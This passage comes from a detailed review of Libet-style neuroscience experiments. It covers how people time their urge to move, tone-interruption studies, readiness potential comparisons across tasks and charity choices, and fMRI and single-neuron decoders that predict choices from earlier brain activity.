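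If the movement makes people report W, the time of their urge, too late, then the true gap between the start of the brain activity and the urge is smaller than Libet thought. If they report it too early, as after the magnetic pulses, the gap is larger.

But this arithmetic treats W as a measurement of when the urge occurred, with some error added. If people infer W, the size of a shift shows only how much weight they give to a beep or a video, not how far their answer is from the time of the experience. Someone who always assumes that they decided a fifth of a second before moving would report −200 ms whether the urge came at −100 ms or at −1,000 ms, and a late beep would still shift the answer only slightly. Libet's correction with skin pulses would not reveal the problem, because it tests how well people time a touch.

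People are unlikely to infer W entirely from the movement. Some of Libet's students reported movements that surprised them and came without any urge, and someone who applied a fixed rule to every movement would have given those a W time too. Partial inference fits the evidence better, but it still leaves the true time of the urge uncertain by an unknown amount. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that an experience has such an exact time.

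The clock also makes early intentions hard to record. The spot completes a turn in 2.56 seconds, and Shum and colleagues assigned each report to the time nearest the key press when the spot was in the reported position. Someone who felt an intention two seconds before the press would therefore be recorded as having felt it 560 ms after the press. Studies of intentions that arise seconds before an action need another way to time them.

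### Interrupting people before they move

In 2008 Matsuhashi and Hallett published a method that does not require people to remember when they decided to move. Participants moved whenever they liked while tones sounded at random moments. If they were already preparing to move when they heard a tone, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise they ignored the tone.

Matsuhashi and Hallett inferred the time of the intention from a shortage of tones shortly before recorded movements. If people can tell they are about to move from 1.4 seconds beforehand, they will cancel the movement when a tone sounds during that period, leaving no movement to record. Few of the recorded movements will therefore have a tone in that period, while earlier tones will be as common as chance predicts. The point at which tones become scarce is called T time. Matsuhashi and Hallett put it at −1,420 ms, more than a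 second earlier than a typical W.

They explained the difference with two thresholds, according to Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) in *Action fluency and conscious intention*. Preparation for a movement builds up gradually. Once it passes a low, "latent" threshold, people can recognise an intention if something directs their attention to it. They become aware of the intention without prompting only when preparation passes a higher threshold. The tones can reveal an intention once preparation passes the low threshold, while people watching a clock report the moment it passes the high one.

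Some everyday cases fit this idea. Gavenas and colleagues point out that people reach for a doorknob without consciously thinking of their intention, but can say what they intend if asked. Whether this counts as a conscious intention depends on what one wants to know. Libet asked when people became aware of the urge by themselves, which can't be determined from an intention they notice only when questioned. But such cases do weaken the view that the brain prepares a movement the person could not have known anything about.

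Gavenas and colleagues identify two assumptions behind T time. One is that people can check their intentions instantly. If the check takes 300 ms, people who cancel after a tone at −1,400 ms will be responding to their state at −1,100 ms, and T will be 300 ms too early. The other assumption is that the check does not affect the preparation. Asking people whether they are about to move could easily create an intention, or interrupt the process that would have led to one.

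In 2019, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues recorded EEG while interrupting people who were making self-paced movements. They found a build-up resembling the RP only before interruptions at which people indicated that they were already preparing to move. This suggested that the RP, including its early part, reflects something people can become aware of when prompted.

The problem is how people answered. According to Gavenas and colleagues, those who were already preparing to move had to answer "yes" by moving immediately. Some may have been too close to moving to stop, and their movement would then count as a "yes" whether or not they had been aware of anything. An RP before those movements would not be surprising. In a 2023 study, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues had people answer with the other hand, and the RP no longer differed between the two answers.

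In a 2020 experiment, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a decoder to interrupt people when an RP seemed to be present or absent. People reported an intention more often when it seemed present. But Gavenas and colleagues note that such decoders usually detect a movement only about 0.6 seconds before it happens, while the RP begins more than 1.5 seconds before. The result may therefore apply only to the late part of the RP.

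### Separating awareness from movements that could not be stopped

Gavenas and colleagues designed an experiment with 24 students to deal with this problem. In each trial, a student waited about three seconds, without counting, and then pressed a key whenever they liked. On average, a tone interrupted 39% of trials, and the students had to stop any movement as soon as they heard it. One second after the tone, they saw a question on the screen about whether they had been preparing to move when it sounded, and they answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" with the left hand.

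Sometimes a student pressed the key anyway. If the press came within 200 ms of the tone, Gavenas and colleagues assumed it was too late to stop and counted it as a failed inhibition instead of a "yes". Failed inhibitions occurred in 24% of the interruptions, while 27% led to "yes" and 40% to "no".

The EEG analysis included 20 of the students and excluded four who had no visible RP. The signal clearly built up before normal movements and before failed inhibitions. But in the last 250 ms before the tone, it did not differ between "yes" and "no" trials. The data were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. (The paper also gives a p-value of 0.004 for this comparison, but that does not match its test statistic of 0.87 and is presumably a misprint.) The slope of the signal over the last second did not differ either.

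When Gavenas and colleagues added the failed inhibitions back to the "yes" trials, the RP-like difference reappeared. This is good evidence that a few very late movements can produce the 2019 result. The "no" trials differed clearly from both failed inhibitions and normal movements. The evidence that the "yes" trials differed from either was weak, but each student contributed only about 20 of them on average.

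The students said "yes" more often the later the tone came, so they were not answering at random. They may have noticed their preparation. But they also knew that they were supposed to move after roughly three seconds, so they could have inferred from the elapsed time that they must have been preparing. The interruption method removes the need to remember a clock position, but it does not prevent this inference.

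### Models of the answers

To find out what could produce such answers, Gavenas and colleagues simulated several ways a movement might start. In the classic model, an unconscious decision switches on a steady rise towards movement, and people answer "yes" if the tone comes after the switch. This model predicts a larger build-up before "yes" than before "no", but they did not find that difference.

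They then tried two kinds of accumulator. In one, a quantity rises in a straight line until it reaches a threshold and triggers a movement. In the other, it wanders up and down at random until it reaches the threshold. They combined each with two ways of answering. People might say "yes" if the quantity was high at the tone, or if it rose during the next 200 ms.

Only the model that combined the random accumulator with answers based on the later rise reproduced the data. Each step of a random process depends very little on the steps before it, so a rise after the tone is almost unrelated to what the quantity did earlier, and the signals before "yes" and "no" look alike. In the straight-line model, a steep rise after the tone means a steep rise before it, so the signals should differ.

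If this account is correct, the basis for saying "I was already preparing" arises after the question. But the evidence for it is limited. The model predicts that the EEG after the tone will rise or fall depending on the answer. Gavenas and colleagues did not see this, perhaps because the brain's response to the tone hid it. They also showed that every model fits if the answers have nothing to do with the readiness potential. They think it more likely that people rely at least partly on some other signal.

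Their candidate is the beta rhythm, brain activity at roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second that weakens over the motor cortex before a movement. The slower part of this rhythm was weaker before "yes" than before "no", which agrees with the 2023 study by Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues. The evidence is not strong, because the standard test found a clear difference but the Bayesian comparison slightly favoured no difference. Even a reliable difference might show only that people can detect their preparation when asked, not that they were aware of it before the tone.

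### Intentions to type a word

Huang and colleagues wanted a task in which people act for a reason and can easily say what they intend. They recruited fluent touch-typists, who had one minute to type as many words as possible from a category such as animals. There were 24 categories. Occasionally a tone sounded between two words, and the question "Were you about to type your next word?" appeared on the screen. Participants who answered "yes" then typed the word they had in mind.

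Because the tone interrupts the typing, nobody can observe when the next word would have come. Huang and colleagues estimated this from each person's usual pauses, which became longer as the minute went on. They calculated how the chance of a "yes" rose as the expected word approached, and took the point where that chance reached 50% as the time of the intention. This was 1,081 ms before the expected word in a first experiment with 23 people, and 1,295 ms before it in a second with 28 people. When they corrected for a bias in their method, the averages of the individual estimates were earlier, at about 1,800 or 1,900 ms before the word.

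These figures are much less precise than they look. The plausible range for the first estimate runs from −1,766 to −395 ms. The 50% point also depends on how readily people say "yes". In the second experiment they did so about half the time, so the 50% point fell near the middle of the tone times. If they had taken "about to" more strictly, they would have said "yes" less often and the estimated time of intention would have been later. Huang and colleagues warn against comparing their estimates directly with clock times.

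They regard the EEG results, from 26 people in the second experiment, as more important. During the second before the tone, an RP-like signal was stronger before "yes" than before "no", the difference that Gavenas and colleagues failed to find.

Touch-typists type each letter with a fixed hand, so the word a person reports shows which hand would have moved first. Before "yes" answers, Huang and colleagues found activity resembling the LRP on the side of the brain opposite that hand. If people had thought of the word only after the tone, there would be no reason for earlier brain activity to match it. This may be the best evidence that people report a plan they already had.

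The effect is weak. It reached significance only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. In a check on 20 of the participants that used a different electrical reference, it was not significant even in a one-tailed test. Huang and colleagues call the evidence modest and ask for a replication.

### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect the comparison between "yes" and "no":

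| | Gavenas and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pressing one key at any time after about 3 seconds | Typing a word from a given category |
| Question after the tone | Were you preparing to move? | Were you about to type your next word? |
| "Yes" and "no" answers per person | About 20 and 33 | About 45 and 46 |
| Period of EEG compared | Last 250 ms before the tone, plus the slope over the last second | Whole second before the tone |
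| Zero level for the EEG | Average from 2.5 to 2 seconds before the tone | Average of the last 10 ms before the tone |

Failed inhibitions are the obvious candidate explanation because they affected the 2019 result, but they probably do not explain the whole difference. Huang and colleagues also excluded cases in which people went on typing instead of answering, which made up only 2.4% of responses in the second experiment. This exclusion may have missed some people who were very close to typing but managed to stop.

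The timing of the tones is a more serious problem. On average, the tones that led to "yes" came 1,096 ms before the expected word, and those that led to "no" came 1,435 ms before it. A signal that grows as the action approaches would therefore be stronger before "yes" even if it had nothing to do with awareness. Comparing "yes" and "no" tones at the same distance from the expected word would test this, but about 90 tones per person may be too few for a reliable result.

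The choice of zero level could also contribute. Huang and colleagues measured the whole preceding second relative to its last 10 ms, so a brief fluctuation just before the tone would shift the measurements for the entire second. They chose this period to avoid assuming when preparation begins. Gavenas and colleagues used an earlier period, which could have removed part of the signal if preparation had already started. But they also found no difference when they analyzed slopes, which avoids this problem.

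Some of the signal in the typing task may come from searching for a word or finding one, and not from preparing to move the fingers. The signal was strongest towards the front of the head, further forward than a typical RP. It was also larger than the RP before words that people typed without interruption, although tones at varying distances from the action should blur the RP and make it smaller. Huang and colleagues suggest that it was larger because the tones tended to fall in longer pauses, when people were searching harder for a word.

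This would also explain why the typists found their question easy. Someone who has just thought of "newt" has something new and definite to report. The students pressing a key had known from the start of the trial which key they would press and roughly when. When asked on screen whether they had been "preparing", they had to judge where preparing began, and it may not have had a definite starting point.

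## Studies comparing brain signals across trials and kinds of choice

Even a perfect measure of W would not settle what the readiness potential (RP) is. To investigate that, researchers have compared recordings from different laboratories, from trials with early and late W reports, from times when people move and when they stay still, and from trivial and consequential choices. Other laboratories have found the same order of events as Libet. But the comparisons do little to support the view that the RP is a decision to move, and the RP may be absent before choices that people care about.

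### How well the gap replicates

Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, pooled studies in which people chose when to make a set movement and then reported when they had intended it or when they had moved. They screened 1,621 articles and kept 37, which contained 43 studies with 804 participants. The table gives their averages in milliseconds. Positive numbers mean that the first event named came before the second. The confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average, and the prediction interval shows where the true result of another similar study would probably fall.

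| Interval | Studies | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of brain activity to W | 6 | 479 | 344 to 614 | 116 to 842 |
| Start of brain activity to movement | 6 | 698 | 409 to 987 | −79 to 1,474 |
| W to movement | 33 | 122 | 89 to 156 | −12 to 257 |
| W to M | 23 | 134 | 111 to 156 | 53 to 214 |
| Movement to M | 33 | 13 | 1 to 24 | −31 to 56 |

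Brain activity began before W, and even the prediction interval for that gap stays above zero, so the order Libet reported was probably not a chance result of testing only five students. The size of the gap is much less certain. Only six studies measured it, with 53 participants in total. They differed in whether they timed the RP or the lateralised readiness potential (LRP), and in how they defined its onset. Six more studies recorded brain activity but did not publish an onset time, and Braun and colleagues asked for the missing times but did not receive them. One statistical correction for missing studies reduces the gap to 422 ms.

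The rows do not add up because they draw on different studies. Subtracting the average W from the average start of brain activity gives a gap of 576 ms, about 100 ms more than the six studies measured directly.

One oddity of the 1983 data is that the students seemed to feel themselves move before their muscles became active. This oddity disappears in the pooled M reports from 33 studies, in which people placed the movement 13 ms after it began.

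Braun and colleagues found only one full replication of Libet's experiment, which Dominik and colleagues published in 2018. According to Triggiani and colleagues, its average W, the reported time of the urge to move, was 105 ms later than Libet's, and its average S, the reported time of a skin pulse, was 193 ms later. That puts W at about 100 ms before the movement and S at about 146 ms after the pulse. Libet corrected W by subtracting S, which moved the urge closer to the movement in his 1983 results. In the 2018 results, the same correction moves the urge further away, to about 245 ms before the movement, which is earlier than Libet's corrected time. Dominik and colleagues suspected that their results differed because, unlike Libet, they had not trained people on the skin pulses. If so, the correction depends heavily on how much practice people have had.

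Replications also have the method's main weakness, because they still compare the onset of an averaged curve with an average report. Finding the gap again makes it more certain that the two averages differ, but it takes other tests to find out whether the RP has anything to do with the urge or the decision.

### Whether earlier signals go with earlier reports

If one event causes another, changes in the first should usually go with changes in the second. In 1843, John Stuart Mill described this way of looking for causes. In Libet's task, if the RP causes the awareness of wanting to move, the RP should start earlier on trials with an early W than on trials with a late W.

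Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer made this comparison in 1999. Eight people watched a Libet clock and pressed a key with the left or right index finger. The researchers fixed the hand in some blocks and let participants choose it on each trial in others. In the W blocks, participants reported when they had first begun to prepare the movement. Haggard and Eimer then split each person's trials into an earlier and a later half by W and averaged the EEG for each half. The mean W was −530 ms in the early half and −179 ms in the late half.

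The LRP started earlier in the early half, at −906 ms compared with −713 ms, but the RP did not. Haggard and Eimer concluded that the RP could not cause the awareness, but that whatever produces the LRP might. Since the LRP reflects the preparation of one particular hand, this would mean that people become aware of preparing a specific movement rather than of a general intention to act. W was also almost the same whether or not people had to choose the hand. If awareness came before that choice, it should have come earlier on the trials that included one.

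Both parts of this result are weaker than they look. The RP was already under way when the recordings began, 2.6 seconds before the key press, so Haggard and Eimer could not measure when it started. Instead, they compared its size in the window from 1,000 to 500 ms before the press. The LRP difference had a p-value of 0.036 in a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would have given about 0.07.

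The order of the LRP and W also depends on how one defines the LRP's onset. Haggard and Eimer fitted two curves to the signal and took the point where they joined as the onset. They calculated that this method gives onsets 377 ms earlier, on average, than waiting for the signal to rise clearly out of the noise. Making their onsets that much later puts the LRP in the early half at −529 ms, practically the same time as W. Braun and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Trevena and Miller in which W came before the LRP.

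Schlegel and colleagues repeated the 1999 experiment in 2013 with data from 20 people. The LRP started at −719 ms on trials with an early W and at −851 ms on trials with a late W, a difference that was not significant and was opposite to the expected direction. They also tried two other definitions of onset, and repeated the analysis for all three with a resampling technique suited to noisy signals. None of the six comparisons within individuals showed the expected relationship, and the RP again did not vary with W. They also noticed that removing either of two participants from the original eight would have made the 1999 result non-significant.

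In one of their six comparisons between individuals, people with an earlier LRP did tend to have an earlier W. But people differ in how long they take to push a key down. In someone who presses slowly, both the brain signal and the urge will come longer before the computer registers the press, even if neither affects the other.

The 2013 study removes the best evidence that the LRP leads to the urge, but it does not show that the two are unrelated. If people partly infer W, as the studies with delayed beeps suggest, errors in their reports could hide a real connection. The interruption experiment by Gavenas and colleagues also found no link between the RP and awareness.

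Libet's conclusion could also hold if the timing of the RP and the timing of the urge did not covary at all. Libet claimed that the RP reflects the start of the movement, not that it produces the urge to move. One process could start the movement while another produces the urge a little later, and their timing need not match. This would fit the claim that the conscious urge doesn't cause the movement, because the urge would be a side effect of a different process from the one that moves the hand. To test this possibility, researchers need to know whether the RP has anything to do with starting movements.

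*Tuning into the brain*, a 2025 analysis of five earlier experiments, argues that the readiness potential (RP) comes late in the processing before a movement and can serve as one source of information for a report of intention. In some tasks, it might prompt the report. People may rely on the signal more in some tasks than in others, which could explain why studies have found different results. But this also makes the proposal hard to refute unless it specifies in advance which tasks should show a correlation between the RP and the report.

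### Whether the RP is specific to deciding to move

Libet's recordings include only movements that took place. If the RP is the brain's decision to move, it should be weaker or absent when people decide to stay still. Trevena and Miller tested this in 2010. A decision to stay still produces no muscle activity with which to align the recordings, so they aligned them to a tone instead. After the tone, people decided whether to press a key. The slow negative build-up was no stronger before a decision to move than before a decision not to move.

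This result is strong evidence against treating such a build-up as a decision to move, because it also occurred when people decided not to move. It is weaker evidence against Libet's more cautious claim that the brain gets ready to move, because someone who may soon have to press a key has a reason to prepare whatever they decide. The tone also makes the task less spontaneous than Libet's, so the signal may partly be an "expectancy wave" like Grey Walter's rather than the build-up that precedes a spontaneous movement.

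Braun and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment in which Alexander and colleagues found RPs that were not followed by movement and attributed them to processes outside the motor system. If this explanation is right, the RP could reflect making a choice or anticipating an event, and a hand movement would be only one of the situations in which it appears.

Awareness of a movement does not seem to be necessary for an RP either. Triggiani and colleagues describe a 1990 study in which Keller and Heckhausen had eight people count down from 3,521 in threes. The researchers watched for small spontaneous movements, such as a flexing wrist, and recorded whether the person had noticed them. RPs preceded the unnoticed movements too, but these RPs were smaller than those before deliberate movements in a Libet task and lacked the usual peak over the supplementary motor area (SMA). Part of the normal RP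 may therefore come from attending to one's own intentions, which Libet's instructions required.

In a 2013 study by Jo and colleagues, a slow negative shift came before only about two thirds of the key presses, and a positive shift came before the rest. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that voluntary action may not require an RP. But noise in a single recording could easily turn a small negative shift into a positive one, so the result does not show that the underlying process was missing a third of the time. It does show that the smooth ramp in an averaged curve is a poor guide to what happens before any one movement.

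### Breathing and recordings aligned to movement

Aligning recordings to the movement can also create false relationships. Recent studies reported that the RP varies with breathing, which suggested that the body's rhythms influence the preparation of voluntary actions. In *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase*, Jeay-Bizot, Schurger and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the original data, collected a new set, and traced the result to a fault in the analysis.

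The RP grows as a movement approaches, and people tend to move at some points in the breathing cycle more than others. Suppose someone usually presses a key while breathing out. Recordings from just before the press will then contain a large RP and a lot of breathing out, while recordings from two seconds earlier will contain a small RP and a different mixture of breathing phases. Pooling these recordings makes the RP look larger during breathing out, even if breathing has no effect on it.

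Jeay-Bizot and colleagues found the same apparent effect in data they had simulated with no link between the two signals. The effect disappeared when they instead grouped whole trials by breathing phase at the moment of movement. Their Bayesian analyses favoured no effect during natural breathing.

The same problem can affect other research on the RP. Attention, muscle tension, expectation and many other things change in the last second or two before a voluntary movement, so each will correlate with a signal that grows over the same period. To show that one of them is related to the RP beyond this shared timing, researchers have to compare moments that are the same length of time before the movement.

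### Choices with something at stake

Libet's students had no reason to flex a wrist at one moment rather than another. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested whether the RP also precedes choices that people make for reasons. They showed 18 people pairs of charity names and had them press a left or right key as soon as they reached a decision. In deliberate blocks, participants chose which charity they wanted to receive $1,000. In arbitrary blocks, each charity would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. Both kinds of block used the same names and movements and differed only in the consequences of the choice. Occasional memory tests gave people a reason to read the names even when their choice made no difference.

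The participants treated the two kinds of block differently. They had rated the charities beforehand, and their deliberate choices matched those ratings 91% of the time, compared with 52% for arbitrary choices, close to chance. Deliberate choices took 2.3 seconds on average, and longer when the person had rated the two charities similarly. Arbitrary choices took about one second however similar the ratings were.

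Maoz and colleagues measured the RP at Cz, an electrode on the top of the head. In the last half-second before the key press, they found a clear RP for arbitrary choices, but the average signal for deliberate choices did not differ significantly from zero. Over the last second, the signal sloped downwards about seven times more steeply before arbitrary choices than before deliberate ones.

If the RP were a general sign that the brain has unconsciously decided, it should have appeared before both kinds of choice. Its absence before deliberate choices would mean that Libet's evidence does not extend to the decisions people usually hold each other responsible for. Maoz and colleagues had predicted this difference from the theory that the RP reflects random fluctuations in the brain. Under that theory, the fluctuations should settle a choice only when the person has no reason to prefer either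 option.

The first analysis did not establish that the RP was absent before deliberate choices, which is hard to show with only 18 people. The Bayes factors for these choices were 0.47 when the charities had similar ratings and 0.97 when they did not, where 1 means the data are equally likely with or without an RP. Maoz and colleagues suspected that a slow drift was accumulating over the longer deliberate trials. They therefore set the zero level of the EEG using the period from 1,000 to 500 ms before the key press, instead of a period tied to the appearance of the names. With this change, the data were three times more likely if there was no RP than if there was one.

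The new zero level removes any build-up from more than half a second before the press, which could include the early part of an RP. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the RP before arbitrary choices remained very clear after the same change. The slopes are better evidence because they do not depend on the zero level. Based on the slopes, a build-up was about eleven times more likely to be absent than present for the harder deliberate choices, and about three times more likely for the easier ones.

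Individual results were less uniform than the averages. Fourteen of the 18 people had a significant downward slope before arbitrary choices, but five also had one before deliberate choices, so "much weaker" describes the signal before deliberate choices better than "absent" does.

The difference in response speed could also matter, so Maoz and colleagues compared the faster half of the participants in deliberate blocks with the slower half in arbitrary blocks. The RPs still differed, but the two groups' average response times were about two thirds of a second apart, and each group had only nine people.

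Speed is related to another difference that is harder to remove, which is how well people can predict when they will press a key. In an arbitrary block, they know they will press about a second after the names appear, whatever they read, so they can get ready early. In a deliberate block, they cannot tell when they will finish thinking. The larger RP before arbitrary choices might therefore reflect how predictable the moment of pressing was rather than how the person made the choice. A version in which people deliberate first and then press at a predictable moment would help to separate the two.

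Another signal may also have hidden an RP. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, point out that an electrode at Cz can pick up activity from neighbouring areas. This includes the centro-parietal positivity (CPP), a positive shift towards the back of the head that grows while people weigh evidence. Careful deliberation could produce a CPP that cancels a negative RP at Cz, leaving a flat line. Fong and colleagues also cite earlier work that found larger RPs before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones, the opposite of the donation result.

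Even a complete absence of the RP before deliberate choices would not show that conscious decisions started them, because other brain activity could have determined the choices before the participants were aware of deciding. The donation experiment weakens the argument that the RP shows everyday decisions are made unconsciously, but it does not provide evidence that they are made consciously.

### Free and forced choices

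Studies disagree about whether choosing freely changes the brain's preparation for a movement. Haggard and Eimer found similar RPs and LRPs whether people chose which hand to move or used a fixed one. But *The mode of movement selection* (Dirnberger, 1998) reports an LRP that began earlier and peaked higher before freely selected movements. Haggard and Eimer suggested that the number of options might explain such differences. Their participants had two options, and people can perhaps keep two movements ready at once, but not the four or more that other studies offered.

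Fong and colleagues avoided this problem by separating the choice from the movement. Their 49 participants saw pictures of balloons and imagined collecting them for a rainbow-themed party. On voluntary trials they chose one of the balloon's two colours. On forced trials the balloon had a single colour, which they had to accept. In both cases they pressed the same key with the right middle finger as soon as they had settled on a colour, and indicated which colour it was only afterwards. Voluntary choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced ones 0.86 seconds.

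Fong and colleagues recorded the CPP and two signals over the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand. One of the two was a rhythm of 8 to 30 cycles a second that weakens before a movement, and the other was a slow negative potential they call the left-hemisphere RP. Just before the key press, none of the three signals differed reliably between voluntary and forced choices. In both kinds of choice, the CPP rose more steeply when people decided quickly, but reached a similar level however long they took. This suggests that people accumulate evidence until they have enough to commit to a choice. For a forced choice the evidence would be the colour on the screen, and for a voluntary one it would include the person's preferences and goals.

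The weakening rhythm showed a similar pattern, although the published statistics don't fully agree. For voluntary choices, the paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the link between speed and steepness, but its test statistic of 1.47 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.14. The link did appear in a separate analysis that did not fix the time window in advance.

These results count against the idea that a free choice has its own distinctive signal just before a person acts on it, but they do not show that free and forced choices are the same throughout. Forced trials also involved a decision, since people had to identify the colour, and the colour of an imaginary balloon had little consequence. On half of the trials the options then changed and people had to decide again, which might have made them treat all their first choices as provisional. The comparison also covered only a few places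 on the scalp. *The neurophysiology underlying Hick's law* (2026), an EEG study named after the finding that choosing takes longer when there are more options, reports a difference between free and forced choices involving frontal regions associated with evaluation. Different regions could supply the evidence for free and forced choices even if the final build-up looks the same.

Unlike the CPP, the left-hemisphere RP began at a fairly constant time before the key press, and its steepness was not reliably related to how quickly people decided. Fong and colleagues suggest that it reflects a late stage that releases the movement, after other processes have mostly made the choice. If the same is true of some of the activity that earlier studies compared with W, its onset shows when the brain began to prepare the hand, and the choice may have begun to form much earlier.

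## Studies that predict a choice from earlier brain activity

Libet's students had only one movement to make, so the readiness potential (RP) could at most indicate that they were about to act. Several laboratories have since given people two options and tried to predict the choice from brain activity that came before the reported decision. Predictions from brain scans have been right about 60% of the time, up to seven seconds ahead, compared with 50% for guessing. Critics suspect that the scans pick up a trace of the person's previous choice. Even if they don't, predictions this weak are compatible with the person not having decided yet.

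### How a decoder works

Suppose researchers want to predict whether someone will press a left or a right button. They give a program called a decoder examples of brain activity recorded before earlier presses, each labeled "left" or "right". The decoder finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. The researchers then give it new examples without labels and count how often its prediction matches the button the person pressed.

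The decoder must be tested on examples that were not used to train it. A brain scan contains so many measurements that some boundary will almost always separate a few examples, even if they differ only by chance. In the scanning experiments below, people usually did ten runs of the task. The researchers trained the decoder on nine runs and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every run. They report the average of the ten scores as the decoder's accuracy.

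Chance level is the accuracy a decoder would reach if the brain activity contained no information about the choice. With two equally common options it is 50%, and with six it is about 17%. If one of two options is more common, always predicting that option beats 50% without any brain data.

Accuracy above chance shows that the activity and the choice are statistically related. The activity might be part of making the choice, or both might depend on something earlier, such as what the person chose last time.

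### Choosing between two buttons

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Participants lay in a scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they chose a left or right button and pressed it immediately. They remembered which letter was on the screen when they decided. On average they pressed 21.6 seconds into the trial, and in 88.6% of trials they reported deciding within the second before the press.

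Soon and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve-cell activity by a few seconds. They trained a separate decoder at each position in the scanned volume, using the activity within a small sphere around it. They did this for every two-second step, starting ten seconds before the press.

Activity in two regions predicted the choice before people reported making it. These were the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and an area stretching from the precuneus to the posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the hemispheres towards the back. The frontopolar signal predicted which button people would press seven seconds before the reported decision. Because blood oxygen responds slowly to neural activity, Soon and colleagues estimated that the underlying activity came up to ten seconds before the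 reported decision. The information was in the fine spatial pattern of activity, as neither region became more active overall during this period.

Activity in the SMA and pre-SMA, which other researchers link to the RP, carried information about when people would decide from about five seconds ahead. But pre-SMA activity carried little information about which button they would choose.

People are unlikely to misjudge the time of a decision by seven seconds, so timing errors, a common objection to Libet, probably don't explain a lead this long. The response screen offered only the last three letters and a symbol for anything earlier. This could have hidden earlier decisions, but participants chose the symbol in only 1.4% of trials. In a later test outside the scanner, eight of them could report any letter, and on average they still placed the decision less than a second before the press.

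The decoder's accuracy is harder to interpret. Soon (2017) reports about 60% in *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment with its full methods. For each run and time step, the researchers estimated one pattern for all the left presses and one for all the right presses, and the decoder classified these patterns rather than single choices. Ten runs gave 20 patterns per person, so 60% means an average of 12 correct out of 20, compared with 10 by guessing. Predicting single choices would probably be harder, because the data for one choice are noisier than an average.

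The figure also comes from the regions that predicted the choice most accurately in a search of most of the brain. Soon and colleagues made their significance test stricter to allow for the number of places and times they had searched. That protects against mistaking noise for a signal, but the accuracy reported for the best regions may still be inflated, because a region is more likely to rank highest if chance has raised its score.

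### A replication and a choice without a movement

Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the button experiment with a more powerful scanner that covered only the front of the brain. In 11 people, they could predict the choice from about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision, with accuracy peaking at 57% just before that decision. The predictive area was again in the frontopolar cortex, but on the left, whereas the strongest frontopolar signal in 2008 was on the right. The replication therefore supports the general region better than the exact location.

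Bode and colleagues also asked participants afterwards how often they had decided early and then waited to press. The average answer was low, at 0.9 on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always), but nine of the eleven participants answered above zero. Some of the early information could therefore have come from trials in which the person already had a conscious plan.

In 2013 Soon, Haynes and others published a version in which people decided whether to add or subtract. When they felt the urge to choose, they noted the letter on the screen. The two numbers appeared only afterwards, followed by four possible answers in random positions. People could not know which finger to use until the answers appeared, so brain activity from preparing to move a particular finger could not reveal the choice.

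In the 17 people analysed, activity up to four seconds before the reported decision predicted the choice. Soon reports accuracies of 59.5% for a frontopolar region and 59.0% for the precuneus and posterior cingulate. The statistical threshold this time did not correct for the number of places searched, so the result is less secure on its own. But two of the regions from the button experiment predicted the choice again, which would be surprising if both findings were noise.

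Electrical recordings predict choices less far in advance than fMRI. Jeay Bizot (2023), in a conference abstract, compared choices that people were instructed to make, planned in advance or left until the last possible moment. A slow brain potential began at least a second before the last-moment choices, but a decoder could not predict which option people would take until very close to the movement. This shows that early preparation need not contain a decision about what to do. It does not refute the fMRI studies, because scalp electrodes may miss fine patterns that fMRI can detect.

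### Recordings from single neurons

In 2011 Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman reported much stronger predictions from recordings inside the brain. They studied 12 patients with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The patients pressed a key whenever they liked and used a Libet clock to report when they felt the urge to press (W).

The researchers recorded 1,019 neurons. Over roughly the last 1,500 ms before W, more and more of them changed their firing rate, especially in the SMA. Some fired faster and others more slowly. A decoder using 256 SMA neurons could detect in single trials that the urge was coming, with an accuracy above 80% at 700 ms before W.

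Some changes may start earlier. Soon notes that when patients took longer to move, the researchers could use an earlier baseline, and they found changes several seconds before the reported decision.

These results strengthen the evidence for Libet's finding because they do not depend on comparing an average report with the start of an averaged curve. The decoder distinguished activity shortly before W from baseline activity, so its high accuracy shows that an urge is near. Unlike the fMRI studies, it did not predict what the person would choose. Some animal studies have a similar aim, including Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues' *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022).

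The patients' recordings do contain some information about the choice itself. According to *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions*, when patients chose which hand to use, neurons on the side of the brain opposite that hand increased their firing more.

Like Libet, the researchers started with urges that had occurred and examined the brain activity before them. A decoder could therefore accurately recognise the last 700 ms before an urge but still raise many false alarms if it ran continuously through a session.

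### The influence of the previous choice

When people try to choose freely between two options many times, they switch more often than they would if their choices were random, and they avoid long runs of the same choice. Someone who knows a person's last choice can therefore predict the next one without looking at the person's brain.

Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, repeated the button task without a scanner and gave a decoder only each person's previous choice. For the 12 people who met Soon and colleagues' standard for balanced choices, the decoder predicted the next button 61.6% of the time, about as well as decoders using brain scans had. Without that selection, accuracy fell to 55.4%, which was not reliably above chance. In a task where people chose between adding and subtracting, the previous choice predicted the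 next one 64.1% of the time.

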